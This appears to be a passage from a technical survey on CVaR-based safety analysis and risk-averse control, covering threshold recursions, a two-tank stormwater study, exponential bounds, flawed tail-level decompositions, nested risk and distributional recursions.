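CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α. Averaging the best quantiles found by the threshold method gives only an upper bound on the best CVaR, because each may come from a different policy. In the example, at α = 0.5, the best quantile is −2 for levels below 0.1, −1 for levels from 0.1 to 0.28, and 1 above that. Their average over levels up to 0.5 is −0.32, while the best CVaR is −1.04. In calm weather, guaranteeing −1 requires the sure option and reaching +1 requires the gamble, so no policy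 can do both.

### Following the policy

The designer picks α and the starting state, finds the best threshold s, and loads the corresponding policy, a table of actions indexed by time, state x and running minimum z. At each step the controller looks up the action for the current x and z, applies it, and updates z if the current margin is a new low. The threshold stays fixed. Two starting states in the same safe set can have different best thresholds and so need different tables.

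Keeping s fixed matters because a policy that optimizes CVaR at time zero may not look optimal later. Economists call this time inconsistency, and Chapman and colleagues discuss it in their 2019 follow-up paper. In the example with α = 0.45, the best threshold at the start is −1, and for that threshold the controller takes the sure option even in calm weather. But if the designer recomputes the CVaR once the weather has been calm, again with α = 0.45, the sure option has a CVaR of −1 and the gamble has one of −0.78, so the designer would now prefer to gamble.

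Both calculations are correct. Viewed from the start, the worst 45 per cent of outcomes consists of the whole cloudburst branch, which has probability 0.10, and the worst part of the calm branch, which has probability 0.35 out of that branch's 0.90. The original plan therefore uses the worst 39 per cent of calm-weather outcomes, which is more cautious than using the worst 45 per cent. This plan is right for a regulator who judges the storm as a whole, but an operator may find it odd that a cloudburst that did not happen should affect what to do now.

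### Accuracy

On a computer, x, z and s all have to take values on a grid. The grid for the running minimum z adds little error. Rounding every margin down to a multiple of δ lowers M by less than δ, however long the trajectory, so it also lowers every policy's CVaR by less than δ. With rounded margins, z stays on the grid and some grid value of s is optimal, so a grid spacing of a tenth of a foot lowers the CVaR by at most a tenth of a foot.

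Errors in D_s are more serious, because the formula divides them by α. They come mainly from the grid for the physical state, since the next water level usually falls between grid points and the program has to interpolate. An error of 0.001 feet in D_s can change the CVaR by 0.02 feet at α = 0.05 and by 2 feet at α = 0.0005, so a grid that is adequate for moderate tail levels may be far too coarse for very small ones.

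### The two-tank stormwater study

Chapman and colleagues tested the method on a stormwater system in which a valve connects two tanks. Water is meant to leave tank 2 through a storm sewer. If the level passes 3 feet in tank 1 or 4 feet in tank 2, water also escapes into a combined sewer, which also carries untreated wastewater and can spill into a nearby river or lake during heavy rain. The margin is zero when both levels are within these limits. Otherwise it falls as the larger of the two excesses grows, to a minimum of −2 feet. The controller sets the valve every 3 minutes for an hour, for a total of 20 steps.

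Runoff enters each tank at a random rate with a mean of 12.2 cubic feet per second, a variance of 9.9 and a positive skew. Chapman and colleagues based these figures on a simulated design storm. Tank 1 has a surface area of 30,000 square feet and tank 2 has 10,000. If nothing drained, an average hour of runoff would raise the water level by about 1.5 feet in tank 1 and about 4.4 feet in tank 2, so tank 2 is the bottleneck.

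They compared the baseline with three design changes. The first replaces the valve with a pump that can move up to 10 cubic feet per second in either direction, the second gives tank 1 its own outlet to a storm sewer, and the third enlarges tank 2 by 20 per cent. Each grid point is a pair of starting water levels. For each design, they counted the grid points from which the best CVaR of M is at least −1 foot. The table gives the increase over the baseline.

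| Tail level α | Pump | Outlet for tank 1 | Larger tank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 93% | 7.9% | 34% |
| 0.05 | 210% | 6.8% | 71% |
| 0.005 | 310% | 5.9% | 110% |
| 0.0005 | 490% | 5.5% | 180% |
| 0.00005 | 900% | 5.4% | 330% |

The pump helps most because it can lift water out of tank 2 whenever tank 1 has room. The valve relies on gravity, and in the model it passes only about 2.8 cubic feet per second when the effective difference in level is 1 foot. The outlet for tank 1 drains the tank where relief is least necessary.

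The percentages for the pump and the larger tank grow as α falls, partly because the baseline set shrinks, so the same gain is a larger percentage of it. The designs rank the same in all five rows, including α = 0.99, where the CVaR is almost the ordinary mean, so the tail levels would not have helped a designer who only wanted to choose among these three changes. They matter more for deciding how much water the tanks can safely hold before a storm.

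I would not, as the designer, lean on the last two rows.

The worst storm in 2,000 and the worst in 20,000 depend on details of the rainfall model. The model draws the runoff independently every 3 minutes, so heavy and light intervals largely cancel. Over the hour, the standard deviation of the inflow to tank 2 is equivalent to about 0.25 feet of water. If one randomly drawn rate lasted the whole hour, the standard deviation would be about 1.1 feet. Real rain persists to some degree, so the true tail is probably heavier than the computed one. Adding the current rainfall rate to the state would fix this, but the state would then have another dimension.

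The exact method took about 54 hours on 30 processor cores for the four designs. An approximate method without the running minimum took about 10 minutes per design on a laptop and ranked the designs in the same order, although it mostly overstated the gains from the pump and the larger tank. Chapman and colleagues recommend the approximation for screening many designs and the exact method for studying the remaining few. They did little to optimise the code, and the recursions for different thresholds can run in parallel.

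### Trajectories without an end

A storm lasts an hour, but a drainage system operates for decades. Wei, Fauß and Chapman (2021), in *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting*, extend the method to a minimum margin over all future time. There is no last step to work back from, so they start with v_0(x, z) = max(s − z, 0) and apply

v_{t+1}(x, z) = min over u of E[ v_t( f(x, u, w), min{z, l(x)} ) ]

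again and again. After t rounds, v_t is the smallest expected shortfall over the first t steps. A longer horizon can only lower the minimum margin, so v_t never decreases, and it cannot exceed the largest possible shortfall. It therefore converges, and Wei and colleagues prove that the limit is the optimal value for the infinite horizon. The best policy no longer depends on time, so the controller needs one table of actions over (x, z) instead of one for every step.

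The starting function matters because the limiting equation has many solutions, including every constant function. Iterating upwards from v_0 leads to the correct solution, which is the smallest one that is nowhere below v_0.

Stopping early understates the shortfall and makes the system look safer than it is. Wei and colleagues stop when the estimated CVaR has changed by at most 0.005 feet between an earlier round and the current one. In their example, the change between rounds 280 and 300 was 0.0048 feet at α = 0.0005. But this test can't bound the remaining error. For example, suppose a system's margin is always 0, except that each step has an independent one-in-a-hundred-million chance of producing a margin of −1. Over an infinite horizon, failure is certain and the CVaR is −1. After 300 rounds, with s = 0 and α = 0.0005, the computed value is only −0.006 and has changed by 0.0004 over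 the last 20 rounds, so the test is satisfied.

Over an infinite horizon with independent disturbances, any finite run of bad weather that has positive probability will eventually happen. With probability one, M is then no higher than the margin such a run produces, so the choice of α makes little difference. The infinite horizon is most informative when a good policy can keep the system safe forever under any disturbance in the model, or when the danger lies mainly in the first few steps. For the city drainage example, a long but finite horizon is more informative.

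Wei and colleagues returned to the two tanks with much gentler runoff, averaging 2 cubic feet per second. A grid spacing of a tenth of a foot gave 51 levels for tank 1, 61 for tank 2 and 21 for the running minimum, or 65,331 grid points. They solved the problem for 21 thresholds, and the 300 rounds took 81 hours on 32 cores. The two water levels alone would need only 3,111 grid points and a single recursion, so adding the running minimum and the thresholds multiplies the work of each round by 441.

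### Dense rewards and a contraction

The infinite-horizon recursion is awkward for learning algorithms because it has many solutions and gives no intermediate rewards or costs, since everything depends on the final shortfall. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) removes both difficulties for a different quantity, the discounted sum of rewards R = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + ….

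The starting point is a method that Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011, which adds a state variable z for the reward collected so far. Losses count towards the shortfall only once they exceed z. In the original recursion, every step has zero reward and multiplies the future value by γ. Repeated updates therefore shrink any bounded function towards zero, and the zero function is the only bounded solution, whatever the problem. The correct solution grows without limit as z falls, so an algorithm finds it only if it starts within a narrow class of unbounded functions.

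Muni and colleagues subtract the part that grows. Write [y]⁻ for the amount by which y is below zero, or 0 if it is not. Their recursion is

V(x, z) = max over u of { [z]⁻ − [z + r]⁻ + γ E[ V(x′, (z + r)/γ) ] }.

The first two terms are the reward for the current step, which is minus the increase in the overspent amount. With a budget of 5, a step with cost 1 has reward 0, and a step with cost 10 has reward −5. These rewards add up to the final shortfall, apart from a term that depends only on the starting budget. The new operator is a contraction on all bounded functions, so the iteration can start from any bounded function.

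In a grid-world test of the method, a robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater. With 5,000 budget levels, a single run produced policies for all tail levels α from 0.01 to 1. At small α, these policies had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy and took a longer route around the craters. A version that learned from sampled transitions agreed closely with the exact calculation, except for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes.

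The redistribution of rewards carries over to a minimum. Charge each step

max( s − min{z, l(x)}, 0 ) − max( s − z, 0 ),

which is how much the present margin deepens the shortfall below s. In the storm with margins 2, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.2, a threshold of s = 1 gives charges of 0, 0.2, 1.4 and 0. They add up to 1.6, the shortfall of M = −0.6 below 1. Luo and Delage describe the same device for sums of rewards under the name return capping. For a minimum, though, the charges are hardly dense. A step costs something only if it sets a new low below s, and when failures are rare nearly every charge is zero.

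The way Muni and colleagues reuse data carries over more fully. Their learning algorithm uses each observed transition to update the values for every budget at once, which is possible because the budget follows from the rewards by simple arithmetic and does not affect the environment. The running minimum also has both properties, so one observed storm can train the values for every z and every s.

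The contraction for discounted sums does not carry over to the minimum. In a discounted sum, the rewards after the first step enter as γ times a new discounted sum, and dividing the budget by γ moves this γ outside the expectation. A minimum satisfies M = min{l(x), M′}, which has no such factor. With the charges above, the recursion adds the expected future value at full weight, so if two candidate functions differ by a constant, an update leaves that difference unchanged.

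One can restore the contraction by changing the horizon, with γ again as the probability that the episode continues for another step, independently of everything else. The recursion becomes

U(x, z) = min over u of { charge + γ E[ U( f(x, u, w), min{z, l(x)} ) ] },

and the factor γ makes it a contraction. The charge at step k now has weight γ^k, which is the probability that the episode is still running, so U is the expected shortfall of the minimum margin over an episode of random length. Optimising over s then gives the exact static CVaR of that minimum. With 3-minute steps and γ = 0.95 the average episode lasts an hour. This also avoids the certain failure of the infinite horizon, since a run of weather that comes once in a thousand years will rarely fall within the episode.

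## Cheaper recursions and what they lose

Adding the running minimum to the state makes planning for the CVaR exact, but it also adds a dimension to the grid and requires a separate recursion for every threshold. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces the idea of enlarging the state at least to a 1977 paper on expected utility. Several methods try to avoid the running minimum. One replaces the minimum over time with a sum of exponentials. Another tracks the tail level α as the extra variable, since α always lies between 0 and 1. A third replaces the static CVaR with a one-step CVaR applied at every step.

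### A sum of exponentials

Costs are easier to follow than margins here. Let g(x) = −l(x) be the cost of a state and G = −M the largest cost along the trajectory. The CVaR of a cost is the average of its largest fraction α, so CVaR_α(G) = −CVaR_α(M). In their 2021 paper on risk-sensitive safety analysis, Chapman and colleagues prove that for any policy and any θ ≥ 1,

CVaR_α(G) ≤ (1/θ) log( E[Y] / α ), where Y = exp(θ g(x_0)) + … + exp(θ g(x_N)).

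The proof has three steps. First, G ≤ (1/θ) log Y, because exp(θG) is one of the terms of Y and the other terms are positive. Second, CVaR_α(log Y) ≤ log CVaR_α(Y). This holds because the CVaR of a cost is the highest mean an adversary can reach by reweighting the outcomes, and under any weights the mean of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the mean. Third, CVaR_α(Y) ≤ E[Y]/α, because Y is positive and so its worst fraction α contributes at most E[Y] to the mean.

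The right-hand side contains only the expectation of a sum, so ordinary dynamic programming can minimise it on the original state space:

J_N(x) = exp(θ g(x)),
J_k(x) = exp(θ g(x)) + min over u of E[ J_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) ].

The bound is then (1/θ) log(J_0(x)/α). Since α appears only in this division, one recursion gives the bound for every tail level. The policy doesn't depend on α either, which is a loss because the best choice in calm weather changed with α in the earlier cloudburst example. A designer can make this policy more cautious only by changing θ.

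The first step loosens the bound by at most log(N + 1)/θ. The third loosens it by log(1/φ)/θ, where φ is the share of E[Y] that comes from the worst fraction α of outcomes. In an example from Chapman and colleagues, with a log-normal Y and α = 0.05, φ is about a quarter when the spread parameter σ is 1 and nearly two thirds when σ is 2. The third step therefore loosens the bound only a little when Y has a fat tail.

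Both of these drawbacks are reasons to choose a large θ. But in the second step, as θ grows, the exponential of the worst outcome dominates all the others and the bound moves towards the worst case. The pond from the first table, whose CVaR at α = 0.10 is −1.25 feet, illustrates this. Suppose for simplicity that only one moment counts, so that Y has a single term.

| θ | Bound on the margin CVaR (feet) |
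|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.07 |
| 1 | −2.14 |
| 2 | −1.72 |
| 3 | −1.78 |
| 10 | −1.93 |
| very large | −2 |

Even the best θ, near 2, leaves a gap of almost half a foot, and the gap widens with more moments. If a trajectory spends on average at least α moments at the lowest possible margin, E[Y]/α is at least the exponential for that margin, so no θ gives a bound better than the worst case.

Clipping the margin also loosens the bound, because each safe moment then has cost 0 and contributes exp(0) = 1 to Y. A trajectory of 25 moments that never overflows therefore has Y = 25. At θ = 22 and α = 0.001, the bound is log(25,000)/22, or 0.46 feet of overflow, even though none occurs. If a designer required a bound below 0.46 feet, no state would qualify.

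### How much of the safe set the bound recovers

Chapman and colleagues tested the bound on the thermostat and on a stormwater system. They simulated the thermostat for an hour in five-minute steps, with random disturbances of up to half a degree either way, under three differently skewed disturbance distributions. They computed a policy for each whole number θ from 3 to 20 and simulated 100,000 trajectories from every starting temperature on the grid. They stopped at θ = 20 because of numerical limits, since the largest stage cost there is e⁴⁰. In the cases they plotted, the simulated CVaR stayed within the bound, as the theorem requires, but no single θ was best for all starting temperatures, tail levels and distributions. They chose θ = 14, which favoured small α.

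The stormwater system had two tanks with limits of 3.5 and 5 feet, and ran for two hours in five-minute steps with θ = 22 and a clipped margin. The table gives the number of starting states the bound accepted, as a percentage of those that met the requirement in simulation.

| Required level ρ | α = 0.99 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.005 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 feet | 74.3% | 77.3% | 76.6% | 76.0% | 72.5% |
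| −1 foot | 82.9% | 84.2% | 83.1% | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| −1.5 feet | 84.4% | 75.6% | 71.2% | 69.9% | 66.0% |

These percentages measure only the slack in the inequality. They leave out any loss from the policy itself, because the comparison set is not the exact safe set S(α, ρ). It contains the states from which the policy that minimises the exponential sum meets the requirement, and a better policy might meet it from more states. As a measure of the slack, the figures look good, and the two sets also had similar shapes.

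Every state meets the requirement in the last row, because the model's state space ends at water levels of 5 and 6.5 feet, 1.5 feet above each limit, so no overflow in the model can exceed 1.5 feet. The bound still rejects 16 per cent of the states at α = 0.99 and 34 per cent at α = 0.001.

This may be acceptable for a first screening, because every state the bound accepts belongs to the safe set if the designer solves the recursion accurately. The bound also works for a policy designed for another purpose. It needs only an ordinary mean, which takes fewer samples to estimate than a CVaR at small α, but this advantage shrinks at large θ, where rare outcomes dominate the mean too.

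### The tail level as a state variable

The 2019 pond paper had used a tighter method, adapted from a 2015 paper by Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone. It starts from a correct fact about a fixed policy. Suppose the first disturbance leads to branch i with probability p_i. An adversary who may multiply the probability of any trajectory by at most 1/α can first decide on the total probability ζ_i of each branch, and then redistribute it within the branch. Moving a branch from p_i to ζ_i uses up a factor of ζ_i/p_i. The factor that remains is p_i/(αζ_i), which is the cap that belongs to the tail level αζ_i/p_i. Hence

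CVaR_α(M) = min over ζ of Σ ζ_i · CVaR_{αζ_i/p_i}(M in branch i),

where the ζ_i sum to one and none exceeds p_i/α. Each branch has its own tail level, and the same split applies again at the next step.

Chow and colleagues turned this into a planning method. The planner stores a value for every pair of a state x and a current tail level y, and picks the best action for each pair. The method suits sums of costs, so Chapman and colleagues applied it to the sum Y. This approach uses the first two steps of the exponential bound but skips the third. With CVaR_α(Y) in place of E[Y]/α, the result would be tighter than the exponential bound if the recursion is correct. They conjectured that it is, and named the equality that still needed a proof.

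It is false in general. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single decision, whose rewards can be read as minimum margins, say in centimetres. The example uses α = 0.5 and has two equally likely branches. In branch A the controller chooses between a certain margin of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In branch B there is no choice and the margin is 10.

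Taking the gamble gives a CVaR of (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The sure option gives 0, because the worst half of outcomes is then exactly branch A. So the best achievable CVaR is 0. In the recursion, the adversary puts weight ζ on branch A, and the tail level there also becomes ζ.

| Weight ζ on branch A | Value with the gamble | Value with the sure option | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
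| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest over all ζ | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The correct calculation finds the lowest value in each policy's column and then takes the better policy, which gives 0. The recursion picks the better action in each row and then takes the lowest of the resulting values, which gives 4. In effect, the recursion's controller learns the adversary's choice of ζ before acting, so it gambles when ζ is above 0.6 and plays safe when ζ is below it. A real controller has to commit to one action in branch A, and the adversary then chooses its weights in response.

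Every number in the table is exact, so a finer grid would not close the gap. The gap comes from exchanging a maximum with a minimum, which can only raise the value. Hau and colleagues conclude that the optimality theorems in the 2015 paper are wrong, and they list several later methods that inherit the flaw, including one applied to motion planning for automated vehicles.

### An error on the unsafe side

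The direction of the error matters most for safety analysis. If every margin in the example were 2 centimetres smaller, the best achievable CVaR would be −2 but the recursion would give 2, so a test at ρ = 0 would accept a state from which no policy passes.

The 2019 method combines this with the exponential steps, whose errors have the opposite sign. Chapman and colleagues called the resulting set an under-approximation of the safe set, and it would be one if the recursion computed the CVaR of Y exactly. If the recursion understates that CVaR, the computed set grows and may contain unsafe states, because the slack in the exponential steps may not be large enough to compensate.

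The experiment by Chapman and colleagues couldn't have exposed the problem, because leaving the valve open is always best for the single pond they used. The recursion therefore only evaluates a fixed policy, for which the decomposition is valid. Because they knew the best policy in advance, they could check the recursion against simulations. The experiment used 66 water levels and nine tail levels from 0.999 down to 0.001, and took about three hours on a laptop.

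Even so, the recursion and the simulation disagreed noticeably at the smaller tail levels. At the worst grid point, the recursion's value for the CVaR of Y was almost 20 times the simulated one. With θ = 10, this makes the recursion more pessimistic than the simulation by log(20)/10, or about 0.3 feet of water. The likely cause is interpolation on a coarse grid.

A note at the end of the 2019 paper credits its first author with finding a "minimax error" in the 2015 paper. In September 2019, Chapman and colleagues submitted a manuscript that claimed a proof for a class of linear systems. The revised 2021 paper used the exponential bound instead, and described it as unknown whether the algorithm of Chow and colleagues bounds the true value from above or from below.

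Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that for any policy whose actions depend on the state and the current tail level, the recursion's value is never below the policy's true CVaR. So the recursion never understates safety, apart from numerical error. A designer can check how much it overstates safety by simulating the finished policy and estimating its CVaR directly.

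### What still works, and what cannot

The decomposition remains exact for a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the tail level, and Hau and colleagues give a short new proof. Evaluating such a policy involves no maximum over actions, so there is no need to swap a maximum with the minimum over ζ. The recursion can compute an existing controller's CVaR at many tail levels in one run.

The quantile version survives even when the planner optimises the policy. Its decomposition is

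VaR_α(M) = max over ζ of the smallest VaR_{ζ_i}(M in branch i), with Σ p_i ζ_i ≤ α.

Here ζ_i is the probability with which branch i may fall below the guaranteed margin, and α is the total budget. In the counterexample with α = 0.2, allocating the whole budget to branch A allows ζ_A = 0.4. The gamble's quantile at that level is 100 and branch B contributes 10, so the guaranteed margin is 10. The sure option would give only 0. We now maximise over both the policy and the split of the budget, and the order of two maximisations can be swapped. Each branch has its own action, so moving the choice of action inside the minimum over branches doesn't change the value either.

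For distributions with jumps, it matters whether the inequality is strict. The constraint Σ p_i ζ_i ≤ α corresponds to the upper end of the interval of quantiles, which is the convention used here. The lower end requires a strict inequality, and Hau and colleagues correct an earlier paper on this point. Neither version is necessary for the minimum margin, because the threshold method is simpler.

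Recursion on tail levels works less well for the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) than for the CVaR. The EVaR of a single random variable is the best exponential bound over all θ, about −1.72 for the pond above. Ni and Lai proposed a recursion for it in 2022, but Hau and colleagues show that this recursion can overstate the value even for a fixed policy. Their corrected formula evaluates a fixed policy correctly, but optimising the policy with it fails, as it does with the CVaR recursion.

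Godbout and Durand trace the CVaR recursion's error to an inconsistency in the tail levels. The recursion's value is exact only if some optimal choice of the adversary's weights on whole trajectories meets two conditions. The weights must factor into weights for single steps, which determine a tail level at each state along the way. The policy, looked up at those levels, must then choose the same actions that produced the trajectories.

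They work through a version of the counterexample with three actions in branch A. The recursion returns a policy that takes action 1 when the tail level is above 0.5 and action 2 otherwise. Starting from α = 0.5, the recursion keeps the level at 0.5, so the controller takes action 2. But given action 2, the worst half of outcomes is all of branch A, so the level there should be 1, and at that level the policy would have taken action 1.

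The same example shows that the method can't always provide a single policy that is best for every starting α, which is one of its main attractions. The best action in branch A is action 2 for α below 0.375, action 3 for α between 0.375 and 0.6875, and action 1 above that. But the consistent tail level in branch A is 0.5 for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and one table can't hold three different actions for the same state and level. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. They leave open whether every history-dependent policy has an equivalent in terms of tail levels without a gap.

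They still see practical appeal in the tail level, because its range is bounded while that of a running total of rewards may not be. This advantage matters much less for reachability, because the running minimum always lies between the lowest and highest margins. A grid of about twenty values was enough in the infinite-horizon tank study. Chapman and colleagues object that the range of margins may be large, but a designer can often clip margins that are far from the boundary. Hau and colleagues also confirm that methods that carry accumulated rewards avoid the exchange problem, and the running-minimum method is one of them.

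### CVaR at every step

Nested risk changes the question. Researchers who work on recursive risk measures, as Chapman and colleagues describe in the paper on maximum costs, replace the conditional expectation in a Bellman equation with a conditional risk measure. For the safety margin this gives

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of CVaR_α( V(f(x, u, w)) ) },

with V = l at the last step. The grid covers only the physical state, there is no threshold to search over, and the policy is a table of actions indexed by time and state.

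What does V(x) ≥ 0 guarantee? The present margin l(x) is then non-negative, and some action makes the one-step CVaR of the next value non-negative. By the guarantee for a single CVaR, the next value is negative with probability at most α. With probability at least 1 − α the system therefore reaches another state where V ≥ 0, and the argument starts again. Over N steps,

P(M ≥ 0) ≥ (1 − α)^N.

For α = 0.01 and N = 100 the right-hand side is 0.37, so the condition allows a failure probability of up to 63 per cent. Guaranteeing 95 per cent safety over 100 steps would require a one-step level of about 0.0005. The same compounding occurs in Samuelson and Yang's stage-by-stage constraint. The true failure probability is often much lower than the bound, but it can approach the bound when failures are very shallow compared with the safe margins, because a small contribution from good outcomes then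 offsets the failures at each step.

Nested risk takes the worst fraction of a worst fraction, which sometimes, but not always, makes it the more cautious criterion. In the table's example, α = 0.1 and a pond's first disturbance leads to one of two equally likely branches. Outcomes not listed in the table peak exactly at the rim, with M = 0.

| Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Nested CVaR | Static CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
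| 1 foot over with probability 0.01 | 0.1 feet over for certain | −0.1 | −0.145 |
| 1 foot over with probability 0.1 | no overflow | −1 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the one-step CVaR is −0.01/0.1 = −0.1 in branch 1 and the same in branch 2, so the nested CVaR is −0.1. The static CVaR pools the branches before taking the worst tenth of outcomes. That tenth contains all the deep overflows, with total probability 0.005, and shallow overflows make up the remaining 0.095, which gives −(0.005 + 0.095 × 0.1)/0.1 = −0.145. The nested CVaR is less severe because it averages the deep overflows with harmless outcomes from their own branch instead of shallow overflows from the other.

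In the second row, branch 1 has a one-step CVaR of −1. The outer CVaR then depends only on branch 1, because that branch's probability of 0.5 is more than α. The nested value is therefore −1, although the overflow happens 5 per cent of the time. The static CVaR averages this 5 per cent with an equal share of outcomes at the rim.

Nested risk is less cautious than static CVaR when the hazard is the same at every step. Suppose the margin at each step is independently 1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, and α = 0.05. A safe state with three steps to go passes under the nested value, which is 0.02, but fails under the static CVaR, which is −0.19. Over long horizons both approach −1.

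For a given policy, nested risk corresponds to an adversary that can multiply probabilities by at most 1/α at each step, and so by at most 1/α^N over a trajectory of N steps. The nested value is therefore never below the static CVaR at level α^N. This bound is too weak to be useful in practice, because α^N is about one in ten trillion for α = 0.05 and ten steps.

Chapman and colleagues tried the reverse in the second part of their 2021 paper. They set the one-step tail level to α^{1/N}, so that the weights along a trajectory multiply to at most 1/α. For sums of costs, they derived a recursion that needs neither θ nor an extra state variable. The resulting risk lies between the mean and the static CVaR, so a state that meets a limit on this risk may still exceed the same limit on CVaR. With 48 steps and α = 0.05, the one-step level is 0.94, which is close to taking the mean at every step.

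Taking the CVaR inside the minimum also changes the result, as it did for the mean. Suppose the margin is now 1, the next and last margin is −1 or 3 with equal chances, and α = 0.8. The one-step CVaR of the next margin is 0.5, so V = 0.5. But the minimum margin M is −1 or 1, and its CVaR is −0.25. V is higher because its CVaR includes the future margin of 3, whereas M can't exceed the current margin of 1.

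### What nested risk gains

The main gain is time consistency. A plan that is best at the start remains best when the designer recomputes it later, because the value of a state doesn't depend on how the system got there. The static CVaR lacked this property in the cloudburst example at α = 0.45. The original plan took the sure overflow in calm weather, but an operator who recomputed the plan at that point preferred to gamble.

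Under nested risk, both would gamble, because the gamble has the higher one-step CVaR whenever the designer computes it. The whole plan's nested value is −1.05, which overstates its static CVaR of −1.31. That static CVaR is slightly worse than the −1.22 of the best static plan, but the designer gets a policy that no operator will want to revise.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the value will be used. A regulator who asks about the worst 5 per cent of storms needs the static CVaR, and the nested value cannot replace it. A robot that replans many times a second has to act sensibly from its current state, and rarely needs the tail of a distribution fixed at the start of its run.

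Risk-averse barrier functions rest on the same one-step idea. A barrier function h assigns each state a number that is non-negative in a chosen safe region and negative outside it. In its usual risk-averse form, the condition is that from every state x some action satisfies

CVaR_α( h(f(x, u, w)) ) ≥ λ h(x), with λ between 0 and 1.

A larger λ makes the system approach the boundary more slowly. Once the designer has found a valid h, the controller only has to check the condition one step ahead, so it needs no grid and no recursion over the horizon. Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames applied CVaR barrier functions to a walking two-legged robot in 2021. Finding h is the hard part, because an arbitrary distance to the boundary may not satisfy the condition.

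The condition keeps the nested CVaR of h non-negative at each future moment separately, so it constrains the lowest value of h along the trajectory less tightly. As before, each step from the safe region leaves it with probability at most α, so the system stays inside for N steps with probability at least (1 − α)^N. The guarantee over a fixed time therefore depends on the step length, which should be part of the specification. With α = 0.01, a controller running at 100 steps per second is guaranteed to stay in the safe region for the first second with a probability of at least 37 per cent, compared with 90 per cent at 10 steps per second.

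## The recursion for the whole margin distribution

Nested risk reduces the future to one number at every step. A calculation that keeps the whole distribution loses nothing on the way. Fix a policy that picks each action from the current state alone, and let Z(x) be the minimum margin of a trajectory that starts at x, as a random variable. Then

Z(x) has the same distribution as min{ l(x), Z(x′) },

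where chance first draws the next state x′ and then draws a margin from the distribution that belongs to x′. Over a finite horizon the calculation starts with Z = l at the last step and works backwards.

The pond in the earlier example is 1 foot below its rim and will next be either 1 foot over it or 3 feet below it, with equal chances. The draws give min{1, −1} = −1 and min{1, 3} = 1, which is the true distribution of M. The recursion with the expectation inside the minimum gave 1 for the same pond. The designer can compute any quantile or CVaR from the distribution.

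The exact planner for the CVaR needed the running minimum because the best action depended on it. With the policy fixed there is no action left to choose, so the physical state is enough. For any threshold m, the recursion amounts to

P(Z(x) < m) = 1 if l(x) < m, and otherwise E[ P(Z(x′) < m) ].

This is the threshold recursion from exact planning without the maximum over actions, and the distributional version solves it for every threshold at once.

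### Why one quantile is not enough

A critic that predicted only the quantile at the chosen level α would need less computation. Taking the minimum with l(x) never reverses the order of two outcomes, so the quantile of min{l(x), Z′} is the minimum of l(x) and the quantile of Z′. But the random draw of the next state mixes several distributions, and the α-quantile of a mixture generally can't be computed from the α-quantiles of its components alone.

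Suppose α = 0.10 and the system moves to state A or state B with equal probability. From B the margin is always 2. From A it is −1 or 2, and the table gives two cases.

| Chance of −1 from A | Quantile at A | Quantile at B | Chance of −1 overall | Quantile overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −1 | 2 | 0.075 | 2 |
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 | 0.25 | −1 |

In both rows the quantile is −1 at A and 2 at B, but the correct overall quantile is 2 in the first row and −1 in the second. No formula that takes only −1 and 2 as inputs can produce both answers. Their average, 0.5, is wrong in both rows. The same problem occurs with the CVaR, which is also −1 at A and 2 at B in both rows, but −0.25 overall in the first and −1 in the second.

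The quantile decomposition of Hau and colleagues gives the correct value for the first row by looking up A at level 0.20 and B at level 0. Because the level changes from branch to branch, a critic that uses this decomposition needs many levels at every state. Averaging over next states does give the correct probability of falling below one fixed threshold, and a critic can learn that probability alone if the designer cares only about that threshold.

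In practice, a quantile critic stores N quantiles and treats them as N equally likely outcomes. Wiltzer, Meger and Bellemare (2022), in *Distributional Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations for Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call the map from a distribution to such numbers a sketch, and the rule that turns the numbers back into a distribution an imputation strategy. An update rebuilds the distribution at each next state, mixes these distributions, takes the minimum with l(x), and reduces the result to N numbers again. This last step can lose rare outcomes. The stored quantiles also bound probabilities. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) uses the rule that if the i-th of N quantiles is at most v, the outcome is at most v with probability at least (2i − 1)/(2N). For example, if the third of 25 quantiles is negative, the failure probability is at least 0.10, provided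 the quantiles are accurate.

### Discounting and contraction

Without a last step, the recursion has too many solutions, as the safety Bellman equation did. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, therefore discount it. In terms of margins, their recursion is

Z(x) has the same distribution as (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), Z(x′) }.

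They draw x′ from a learned model of the dynamics, so the spread of Z reflects uncertainty about the model as well as noise in the system.

Yu and colleagues use Banach's fixed-point theorem, which applies to contractions, to infer that the recursion has a unique solution. For the claim that the recursion is a contraction, they cite earlier work on sums of rewards. A short direct proof for the minimum uses the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average gap between the quantiles of two distributions at the same level. *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it through quantiles in this way. Equivalently, it is the smallest average gap achievable by pairing the outcomes of one distribution with those of the other.

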